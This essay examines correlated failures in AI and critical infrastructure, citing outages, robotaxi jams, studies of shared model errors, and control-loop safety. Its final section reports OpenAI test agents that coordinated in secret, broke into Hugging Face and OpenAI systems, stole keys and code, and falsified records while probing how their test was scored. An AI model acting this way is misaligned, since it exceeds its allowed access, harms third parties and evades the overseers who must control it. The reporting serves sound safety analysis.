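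Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, the company disabled both versions for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after nineteen days offline.

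Most users probably lost little. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few people could have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's older models still worked. Anyone who had already built a product around it had to switch to an older model or a competitor's. The partners who used Mythos 5 probably lost more, since Anthropic claims that no other model is as good at finding security holes. Some American partners regained access by the end of June.

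Fable 5 also came back with a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A company that had tested the model in its first three days therefore had reason to test it again.

On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT returned errors to many users for much of the day after a routine operating system update disconnected a large number of OpenAI's servers from the network. That August, OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. ChatGPT kept working, but so many users complained about losing the model they were used to that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days.

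The recorded losses from outages are mostly of time and convenience, but the records don't show how many customers still had staff who could do the work by hand.

### CrowdStrike and the beta factor

All of these customers lost a service that somebody else ran. A fault can also reach customers' own machines. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a small configuration file to Windows computers that ran its security program. The file made the program try to read a 21st input when it had only 20, so it read memory that it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. Many computers crashed again every time they restarted.

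CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of them were at airlines, banks and hospitals, because those organisations buy this kind of software. A technician often had to go to the computer, start it in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Delta Air Lines needed about five days to get back to normal.

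In this first stage, millions of machines failed because they had all received the same file. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. No computer crashed another, so the reproduction number for crashes was zero, and an operator who looked only for failures that spread between machines would have missed the danger.

Common causes matter most where a designer relies on a backup. Suppose that each of two units fails with probability p when someone needs it. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability p². In the 1970s nuclear engineers introduced a simple correction, the beta factor, written β. It is the share of each unit's failures that comes from a cause affecting both units. The two then fail together with probability

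βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose each of two units fails with probability p = 0.01, and a tenth of those failures come from shared causes (β = 0.1). The probability that both fail together is then 0.001 from shared causes plus 0.000081 from separate failures that happen to coincide, or 0.001081. If the units were independent, it would be 0.0001, so the shared causes make a double failure about 11 times as likely.

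Adding a third unit hardly helps. If the shared cause disables all three, the probability that they fail together is just over one in a thousand, almost the same as for two. For three independent units, it would be one in a million. More reliable units don't solve the problem either. In the Cybertruck example, two independent sets of steering motors fail together once in 100 million drives. With β at 0.1, they fail together about once in 100,000 drives, a thousand times as often. The designer has to reduce β by removing whatever the units share.

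β is close to 1 for two copies of one AI model reading the same message. Researchers can measure whether it is much lower for models from different companies.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalising "algorithmic monoculture" in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Suppose two firms hire from the same applicants, and an algorithm judges them slightly better than either firm's managers do. Each firm has good reason to adopt it. But if both do, the second firm to hire uses the same ranking with the same errors, whereas its own managers might have noticed someone the algorithm had underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both firms can end up with worse employees, even though each chose the more accurate method.

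In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions that both get wrong. They compared every pair among 71 models that answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and among 349 models that answered 12,032 questions from another. When both models were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the second, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing.

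Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were no doubt a poor fit, so not all of these rejections were unjust. When firms had to compete for a limited number of workers, the results were mixed. Firms did best with the latest models, despite their similar errors, and the applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one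 they wanted if every firm used the same model.

Guessing is a lenient standard, though, because some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are more tempting. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), Jo, Garg and Raghavan reanalysed both sets of answers with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. (Garg also worked on the earlier study, and Raghavan co-authored the 2021 theory.) Most of the excess agreement on the first leaderboard disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

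Suppose that half of the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and that two models each get 1% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones wrong. Each model will be wrong on 10% of questions overall. Even if the models have nothing else in common, both will be wrong on 1.81% of questions, rather than the 1% expected if errors were equally likely on every question, because both make most of their errors on the hard half.

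The method Jo and colleagues use can miss a real monoculture, because it treats any question that all the models miss as simply a hard one. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, even those seemed unrelated for this reason. The second leaderboard has a wider range of models, and there they found groups that matched the models' origins better than their skills, which they take as evidence of some real monoculture.

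In the invented example, the two models fail together 1.81% of the time whatever the reason, which is exactly what the beta-factor formula gives for p = 0.1 and β = 0.1. So hard questions alone can make a backup much less useful than it looks. The reason the models fail together matters when the hospital chooses a remedy. If they share training data, a differently trained model should help. If the messages themselves are hard to read, the hospital would do better to ask patients to choose a date from a calendar.

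Attempts to combine models provide more direct evidence. Engineers have long hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and letting the programs vote. In an experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer mentioned earlier, found that such programs often failed on the same inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested the idea with twelve AI models, which wrote solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages. Letting five solutions vote raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought. When all the solutions came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the improvement expected from independent failures. On this evidence, combining different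 models is worthwhile, but their shared failures remove more than half of the expected benefit.

A majority vote among AI models is sometimes less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested fifteen models, and those that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one.

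Different AI models can also make the same mistakes in medicine. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) put models into groups of three, and on average all three gave the same wrong answer to about 6% of questions. The figure reached 9% for the group of most advanced models when they could consult retrieved documents, perhaps because they read the same ones.

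In the largest recent comparison, *When Does Combining Language Models Help*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while the correlations between pairs of models had predicted only 2.3%. Testing models two at a time may therefore underestimate how often a whole group fails. The evidence is weaker than the size of the study suggests, because 17 problems is a small number and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong. Chen published the work through his own company, and had earlier had to correct a marking program that misread some models' answers.

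*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Much of this correlation probably comes from how the errors are calculated. Each error is the forecast minus the actual outcome, which is the same for all three models, so a surprising event makes even independent forecasters wrong in the same direction.

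*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested AI models as judges of pairs of answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as between Google's own models. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and one of the open-weight judges was only 0.07. The hospital might therefore get a more independent check from a weaker model than from another leading one, though it would also get more false alarms.

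### The IMF's warning

The International Monetary Fund's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (May 2026) warns of "correlated failures" that could disrupt payments and confidence across the world's financial system. It argues that banks share so much software and so many suppliers that one security hole can exist in all of them. Advanced AI makes such holes much cheaper and quicker to find, and attackers can use them before defenders have installed a patch. The paper gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find and exploit holes in every major operating system and web browser.

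The shared flaws that most concern the IMF are in ordinary software, and attackers can use AI to find them. The warning would stand even if no two AI models ever made the same mistake. The scenario is closer to the CrowdStrike outage, but caused by an attacker instead of an accident. The IMF's list of reasons, which the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York reprinted (EACCNY), adds that relying on a few AI models increases the damage from any single weakness, but the IMF doesn't say by how much. It also accepts that, for now, specialised banking software is harder to attack than open-source code, and that few people have access to the most capable models. It expects both protections to erode quickly.

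Two months later, in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) called for supervisors to find out which AI systems financial firms depend on, and whether automated trading strategies have become so synchronised that prices move together. If many funds relied on similar models, they might all sell in the same minute and cause a crash, even if each decision was reasonable on its own.

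### Switching suppliers and faster repairs

People who worry less about concentration reasonably argue that a customer who loses one supplier can use another, and that a large supplier fixes faults faster than its customers could.

Switching works best when a service disappears. Fable 5's users had other models available the same evening, and Anthropic found in its own tests that many of those models could do the tasks that had alarmed the government. During the Amazon outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them, though changes were slow to pass to and from Virginia. The outage revived arguments among engineers about spreading work over several regions or leaving the public cloud (InfoQ, 2025).

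Customers have to prepare before they can switch to another supplier's model. Someone must pay for the second copy, adapt the prompts to the other model and test the result, and the other supplier needs enough capacity for everyone who switches at once. Competing suppliers may also depend on the same company. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many people. Switching helps much less with shared mistakes. A hospital whose model is down can turn to a competitor's, but if its model has misread an ambiguous date, nobody will have noticed a reason to switch, and the competitor's model may well misread the date too.

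The reply about repairs is also partly right. AWS traced its outage to the directory within fifty minutes and restored the entry in under three hours, and the repair reached every customer without their having to do anything. Repairs to a hosted model reach customers the same way. CrowdStrike, however, withdrew its file in little over an hour but couldn't reach the computers that had already crashed. Fast repair therefore depends on where the fault is, and a supplier that can send everyone a fix within minutes can also spread a fault that quickly.

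Customers of a shared supplier fail together, even if the supplier is more reliable than the systems it replaced. Suppose two neighbouring hospitals run separate booking systems, each down at random for 20 hours a year. Both are down together for less than three minutes a year (20 × 20 / 8,760 hours). If they move to a shared supplier that is down for only 5 hours a year, each hospital has much less downtime. But both are now down together for all 5 hours, about a hundred times as long as before, and neither can send its patients to the other. The town may be worse off even though each hospital is right to move, much as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example of the two firms. Governments therefore also have a reason to take an interest in suppliers whose individual customers are content, as the European Union does with the cloud companies its banks use.

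Suppliers can reduce this problem without giving up speed. After the 2024 crash, CrowdStrike began to release such files in stages, so that a bad one would crash a small group of computers before it reached the rest. AWS is limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once. An AI company can give a new model to 1% of its customers first. Releasing in stages works well for a fault that crashes computers, because somebody notices within minutes. But a model that misreads dates keeps running, so the new version could reach every hospital before anyone noticed.

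## AI in control of physical equipment

Once the hospital connects a model to its drug pumps, the model's output can move equipment directly.

### Control loops and degrees of authority

Engineers describe automatically controlled equipment as a control loop. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target and calculates what to change, and an actuator, such as a pump or a valve, makes the change. The sensor then measures the result, and the loop starts again. In an insulin pump, for example, the sensor measures the patient's blood sugar, the controller calculates how much insulin would bring it down to the target, and the pump delivers that amount. The controller doesn't need AI and may be a formula that fits on one page.

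An AI model can have different degrees of authority over an insulin pump. It can advise by suggesting a dose to a nurse, who decides whether to give it and may catch a bad suggestion. It can set a target blood sugar level for a conventional controller, which runs the pump to reach that level and can refuse a target outside a fixed range. Or it can have closed-loop control, in which it sets the flow of insulin and no person approves each change. Closed-loop control has neither of these checks, so any protection has to come from elsewhere.

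In 2016, a model from Google's AI company DeepMind recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and staff decided whether to use them. By 2018, the model was changing the settings itself every few minutes. The local control system checked each change against fixed limits, and staff could take over.

### What an independent safety system can stop

Many industrial plants have a second, simpler system used only to prevent accidents. It works outside the main control loop, with its own sensor, fixed rule and means of cutting off the actuator. For the insulin pump, it could be a second sensor and a switch that stops the pump whenever blood sugar falls below a certain level. Engineers can test such a short rule thoroughly, and it works regardless of why the model gave too much insulin.

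Suppose the model would cause a dangerous overdose once a year, and the safety system fails one time in a hundred. The hospital then has an overdose about once a century. Now suppose the safety system shares the model's sensor to save money, and a tenth of the overdoses happen because this sensor reads too high. The safety system misses all of those, so the hospital has an overdose about every nine years.

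Shutdown systems work best for machines that are safe when they stop, such as lifts. Even a fully independent shutdown system can't help a patient who is getting too little insulin, because stopping the pump would make things worse. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and when generators disconnected to prevent damage in the 2003 blackout, their customers lost power.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months because software with no AI in it repeatedly pushed their noses down. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 157, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*.

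The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added a program called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like the older model. When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. In both accidents, a single sensor failed and MCAS put the aircraft into dives that the pilots could not counteract (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020).

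Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Comparing the two would have revealed the fault, and MCAS could then have switched itself off, since the pilots could fly without it. MCAS could also act again a few seconds after a pilot corrected it. The Lion Air captain corrected it more than twenty times before the crash.

Boeing relied on the pilots as the final safeguard, but it had left MCAS out of their manuals. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists Boeing's assumptions about pilots unfamiliar with the program among the company's basic mistakes, and Business Jet Traveler mentions faulty assumptions about how fast pilots would respond. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond to a fault of this kind in about four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012.

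The pilots had switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew had the same fault, used the switches and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew used them too, but the aircraft was then flying so fast that they apparently couldn't turn the wheel that moves the stabiliser by hand. An override that operators know about can therefore still fail if they use it too late.

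Boeing's revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the plane's angle becomes too steep, and can't push the nose down further than the pilots can pull it up. These changes limit what the program can do without making it more sophisticated.

HSToday's column on the AI control problem cites the 737 MAX accidents as a warning about automation whose workings pilots can't see. MCAS was hidden from pilots, but Boeing could have described it in a page of the manual, whereas nobody could describe a large model that completely. But the accidents also support Arkoudas's view that regulators should look at what software controls, since people could read every line of MCAS and it still contributed to 346 deaths.

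### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis. Its AI steers and brakes in closed-loop control, but can send requests for help to company staff. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's cars stopped in the road.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from staff that it is safe to go. During a large power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed and some cars waited in the street. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

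A small overload can cause long delays. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Waymo's remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If 30 arrive each minute, most cars get an answer almost immediately. If 50 arrive, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait seven and a half minutes. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote staff it has for each car.

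Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a badly managed queue could produce "spiraling delays". Smith also noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. If a blocked car also sends a request for help, the jam adds to the queue that caused it, much as failed renewals did in the Amazon outage. Smith calls this speculation, and Waymo has confirmed only a backlog.

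City officials described the effects at the hearing. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times after the power cut stopped them. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the power cut. The officials did not claim that the cars prolonged the power cut.

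SFCTA also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which is hard to reconcile with the total Bay Area fleet of more than 800 that Jacobs gives for Waymo in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. The 1,500 figure may count stops rather than cars. Either way, Waymo's cars weren't the only cause of the gridlock. The company mainly blames the dark traffic lights, which also held up human drivers.

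San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had to text Waymo's co-chief executive the locations of stopped cars. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that he texted about a blocked fire engine at 5:46 pm, fourteen minutes before Waymo suspended its service. Waymo told him at 8:24 that all the locations he had sent were clear.

Experts disagree about the remedy. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the same reporters that the cars could have avoided the jams if they hadn't needed to ask remote staff. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, instead wants the government to require backup remote staff for such emergencies. Waymo has mostly followed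 Riggs's approach by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they hesitate less. Whether this is wise depends on how often staff had told a car not to go, which Waymo's account leaves out.

### Baidu in Wuhan and a second jam in San Francisco

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police attributed the outage to a "system failure", according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports no injuries, although videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars. One passenger's journey, which should have taken twenty minutes, took nearly two hours, much of it spent on an elevated ring road.

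Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central systems. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the same explanation and adds that the lost connection triggered a rule, meant to minimise risk, that made each car stop where it was. This explanation is not an official finding. If it is right, the rule probably made sense for one car on a quiet street but was a poor choice for a hundred cars on main roads. No car caused another to stop, so this was a common-cause failure, like the CrowdStrike crash.

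Chinese regulators stopped issuing new licences to all autonomous driving companies, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China was authorising robotaxis again by 23 July. 凤凰网 describes a draft national standard that would require a car to handle a lost connection safely by itself.

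Waymo's cars contributed to another serious traffic jam in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to watch the fireworks. In a letter to the state's transportation secretary, Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides for police and fire crews had not worked as designed. He asked for new state rules, including one requiring proof that robotaxis can handle large incidents (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026)).

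### How far AI control has spread

Road transport is the clearest case of AI in closed-loop control. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* reports that Waymo operates in 13 areas of the United States, and that the company's own data show 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, the jams still matter, because a low average crash rate doesn't show how many cars may fail on the same evening.

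California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026 after its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. The company has since paused freeway rides everywhere. This looks like the repair problem that Manheim described.

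The best evidence for power and water is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance for operators that CISA published with eight partner agencies in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and run physical equipment. The guidance arranges possible uses of AI by level, from the sensors and valves up to the company's offices. In most of its examples, the AI gives advice, such as a warning that a machine may soon need maintenance. Large language models, the type behind chatbots, typically belong in the offices. Some local controllers already run small trained models, which can detect unusual readings, balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state.

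The list mixes established uses with potential ones, so it doesn't show how many utilities have adopted any of them. HSToday's column claims that AI already decides how to route power across thousands of substations, but it names no utility that lets AI do this. Using AI for advice is probably common in power and water, while closed-loop control by a trained model seems limited to narrow tasks.

A model's advice can also cause trouble. Suppose two of a utility's 200 generators are about to fail. A model flags both, but also flags 5% of the healthy ones. The staff get about twelve warnings, ten of them false, and may start to ignore them all. CISA warns that too many alarms can distract people into making mistakes, and tells operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

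The agencies are much more cautious about closed-loop control. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. They also warn that closer links between automatic actions, which Perrow calls tight coupling, raise the risk of cascading failure. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. Where possible, they recommend that the plant send data out to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back into the plant. A model that can only receive data can't operate equipment directly, though it can still give bad advice.

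The guidance is voluntary, but it also describes obstacles that would slow the adoption of AI even if nobody followed it. Old equipment often produces data in incompatible formats, and AI may respond too slowly for some control tasks or fail to meet the safety standards operators must satisfy. Conventional controllers already do much of this work well, so a utility may have little reason to replace them.

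These obstacles support Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly in safety-critical work. Robotaxis are the main evidence against their view. Waymo's recall in December 2025 covered about 3,000 cars, and its recall in June 2026 covered nearly 3,900, which suggests that the fleet grew by roughly 30% in six months. But Waymo started in 2009 as a Google project, so the rapid growth came after more than a decade of development. It also owns its cars and can update the software in all of them, while a country's water companies would each have to adapt their own pumps, often of different ages and makes. Adoption could therefore stay slow in water for years even if it is fast in transport.

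Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 3 December, that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect their systems from the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which exposed them to attacks they still struggle with. An AI error at a bank might cause an unnecessary fraud alert, they write, but one in a utility's control system could cut off power or water.

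They also stress that AI needs power, water and telecommunications, and that those services increasingly use AI. Of the two dependencies in the loop that Kolt and colleagues imagined, AI's dependence on infrastructure is well established. Infrastructure's dependence on AI is weaker for now, because a utility that uses AI only to schedule maintenance can keep supplying power when the AI stops. The utility would depend on AI more if it let AI run equipment and lost the staff who could run it without AI. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave people with fewer chances to intervene.

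### Gartner's forecast for 2028

Gartner (2026), a business research company, predicted in February 2026 that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its example is a model that misclassifies ordinary electricity demand as instability and cuts power to whole regions. Gartner gives no probability and does not explain its method, but refers clients to a separate report.

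CybersecAsia criticises the forecast for appearing in a press release without full methods, and argues that bad management of automated systems is a bigger danger than AI itself. It points out that operators shut down the Colonial Pipeline in 2021 as a precaution after an attack on the company's business computers. The two experts it names run security companies, so they have an interest in the question too. One of them, Darren Guccione, also warns that a single misconfiguration can cascade, which is close to Gartner's own argument.

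We can estimate what the forecast would require. The G20 has 19 member countries, and nearly three years remained until the end of 2028, which makes about 55 country-years. If each country had a 1.25% chance of such a shutdown each year, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0125)⁵⁵ ≈ 0.5

A rate of 1.25% a year means one shutdown per country every eighty years. Between 2010 and 2019, three G20 countries (India, Turkey and Argentina) had blackouts that cut power to much or nearly all of the country. Those three alone come to about 1.6% per country per year, and AI caused none of them. For Gartner's forecast to be more likely than not to come true through power cuts alone, AI would soon have to cause such blackouts almost that often, but its role in the power sector is still mostly advisory.

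Critical infrastructure includes telecommunications and transport as well as electricity, which makes Gartner's forecast more likely to come true. The badly configured router that grounded American aircraft in late 2026 caused almost exactly the kind of failure Gartner describes, but no one has attributed the configuration to AI. The forecast is also vague about what would count. If a model's error combined with a broken sensor and an inattentive operator, people could argue for years about whether AI had caused the shutdown, just as they still argue about what caused the Chernobyl disaster. A shutdown that clearly began with AI is possible by 2028, but on this evidence it is less likely than not.

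Gartner's main recommendation is a "kill-switch" or other override for authorised operators. An override that stops the plant could cause the very shutdown that Gartner fears. CISA gives better advice because it recommends a way back to conventional automation or manual control, so that the plant can keep running without AI. CISA also warns that staff may lose the skills for this, as could happen if a water company maintained its manual controls for ten years but nobody on the night shift ever used them.

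## AI agents acting on other computers

On 6 May 2010, trading programs drove American share prices into a runaway fall without operating any physical equipment. The programs reacted to one another's trades without a person approving each one, though they weren't AI agents in today's sense.

### The flash crash

The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the two American market regulators, published a joint report on the crash that September. They said the crash began at 2:32 pm, when a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The price of these contracts followed an index of large American companies. The company set the program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

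The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms that use programs to trade in fractions of a second and try not to hold anything for long. They soon held more contracts than they wanted and began selling, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

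A simplified calculation shows how such a loop can keep growing. If each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading within the next minute, the program then sells another 0.09m contracts, so R, the number of further failures per failure, is 0.09m. R passes 1 when m reaches about 11, meaning that each contract changes hands about eleven times. The regulators didn't measure m, and other sellers had joined in by then.

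The price fell 3% in the four minutes from 2:41, then another 1.7% in about 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and a few sold for a cent, but most had recovered by 3 pm. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

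People still argue about who was to blame. The exchange disputed the emphasis on the fund's program, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader, saying his fake orders had contributed. There is less dispute about the halt, which worked because it was automatic, every trade in that contract went through one exchange, and stopping for five seconds hurt nobody. An AI agent with internet access, however, doesn't have to go through any single system.

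### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit security holes. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, since OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. On 8 July some agents began leaving messages for one another in a service they shared, and their search for a way to pass the test led them to attack Hugging Face.

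Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which tests what AI models can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They count roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

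Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, whereas Hugging Face thought they were trying to steal the answers. The agents expected a program to read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing units, copied four private collections of code and took keys to several internal services. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen keys and reported the attack to the police. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. Such tampering could have done the most damage, because a corrupted model would have reached everyone who downloaded it.

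Hugging Face later reported that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that these five datasets don't represent the full extent of the breach. The agents also got into an internal database and gained permission to change some code, although Hugging Face found no changes to the software it had released.

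The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They say these agents made mistakes. About 7% of the records they examined contained entries that the attacking agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. The rough counts are probably sound, but the investigators are less sure of their account of what individual agents were doing.

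### How long it lasted

Accounts differ on how long the attack lasted because they choose different events as its start and end. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The agents spent the first two days preparing on other computers. They were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and Dubach notes that the company corrected its wording on this point.

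| Period in July 2026 | From (UTC) | To (UTC) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the activity that Hugging Face recovered | 9 July, 02:28 | 13 July, 14:14 | about 4½ days |
| Activity inside Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:38 | 13 July, 14:14 | about 2½ days |
| Last recovered action to OpenAI's alert | 13 July, 14:14 | 19 July, 12:03 | almost 6 days |
| Alert to the first runs being stopped | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | about 5½ hours |

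OpenAI's own problem lasted much longer. Its agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and they were still breaking into its internal systems on 19 July, when an alert led staff to stop the test. The next day, OpenAI realised that its agents had probably carried out the attack Hugging Face had announced on 16 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

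### What stopped the agents

One fairly comforting reading of these events is that an agent is only as dangerous as its access, which the owner of a computer can take away. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools and locked the agents out on 13 July. Some of the agents found that their keys no longer worked. One told the others that its key was now invalid, and another assumed from the errors that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

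But most of the agents had already gone before Hugging Face locked them out. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them, but don't know what it was. The group that Hugging Face locked out was therefore much smaller and less organised than the one that had broken in, and nobody knows how well the lockout would have worked a day earlier. Other agents went on attacking OpenAI's own systems afterwards.

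The other reading is that people noticed too late. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to an earlier run of the same test and decided not to stop it. In early July the agents' traffic overloaded the service they were using for messages, and staff found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI replaced the service, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had set up a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

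The new board also shows how repairing a program differs from repairing a model. OpenAI could rebuild the service in a day, but the model kept using such boards, as agents had during its training.

Both readings are partly right. Withdrawing access works only if someone knows there is access to withdraw, and for most of the attack nobody did. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this estimate itself, after learning what to look for.

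One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and perhaps the last. Dubach is more cautious and points out that one unusual test with reduced safeguards can't show how often agents will do this.

### Other agents that left their tests

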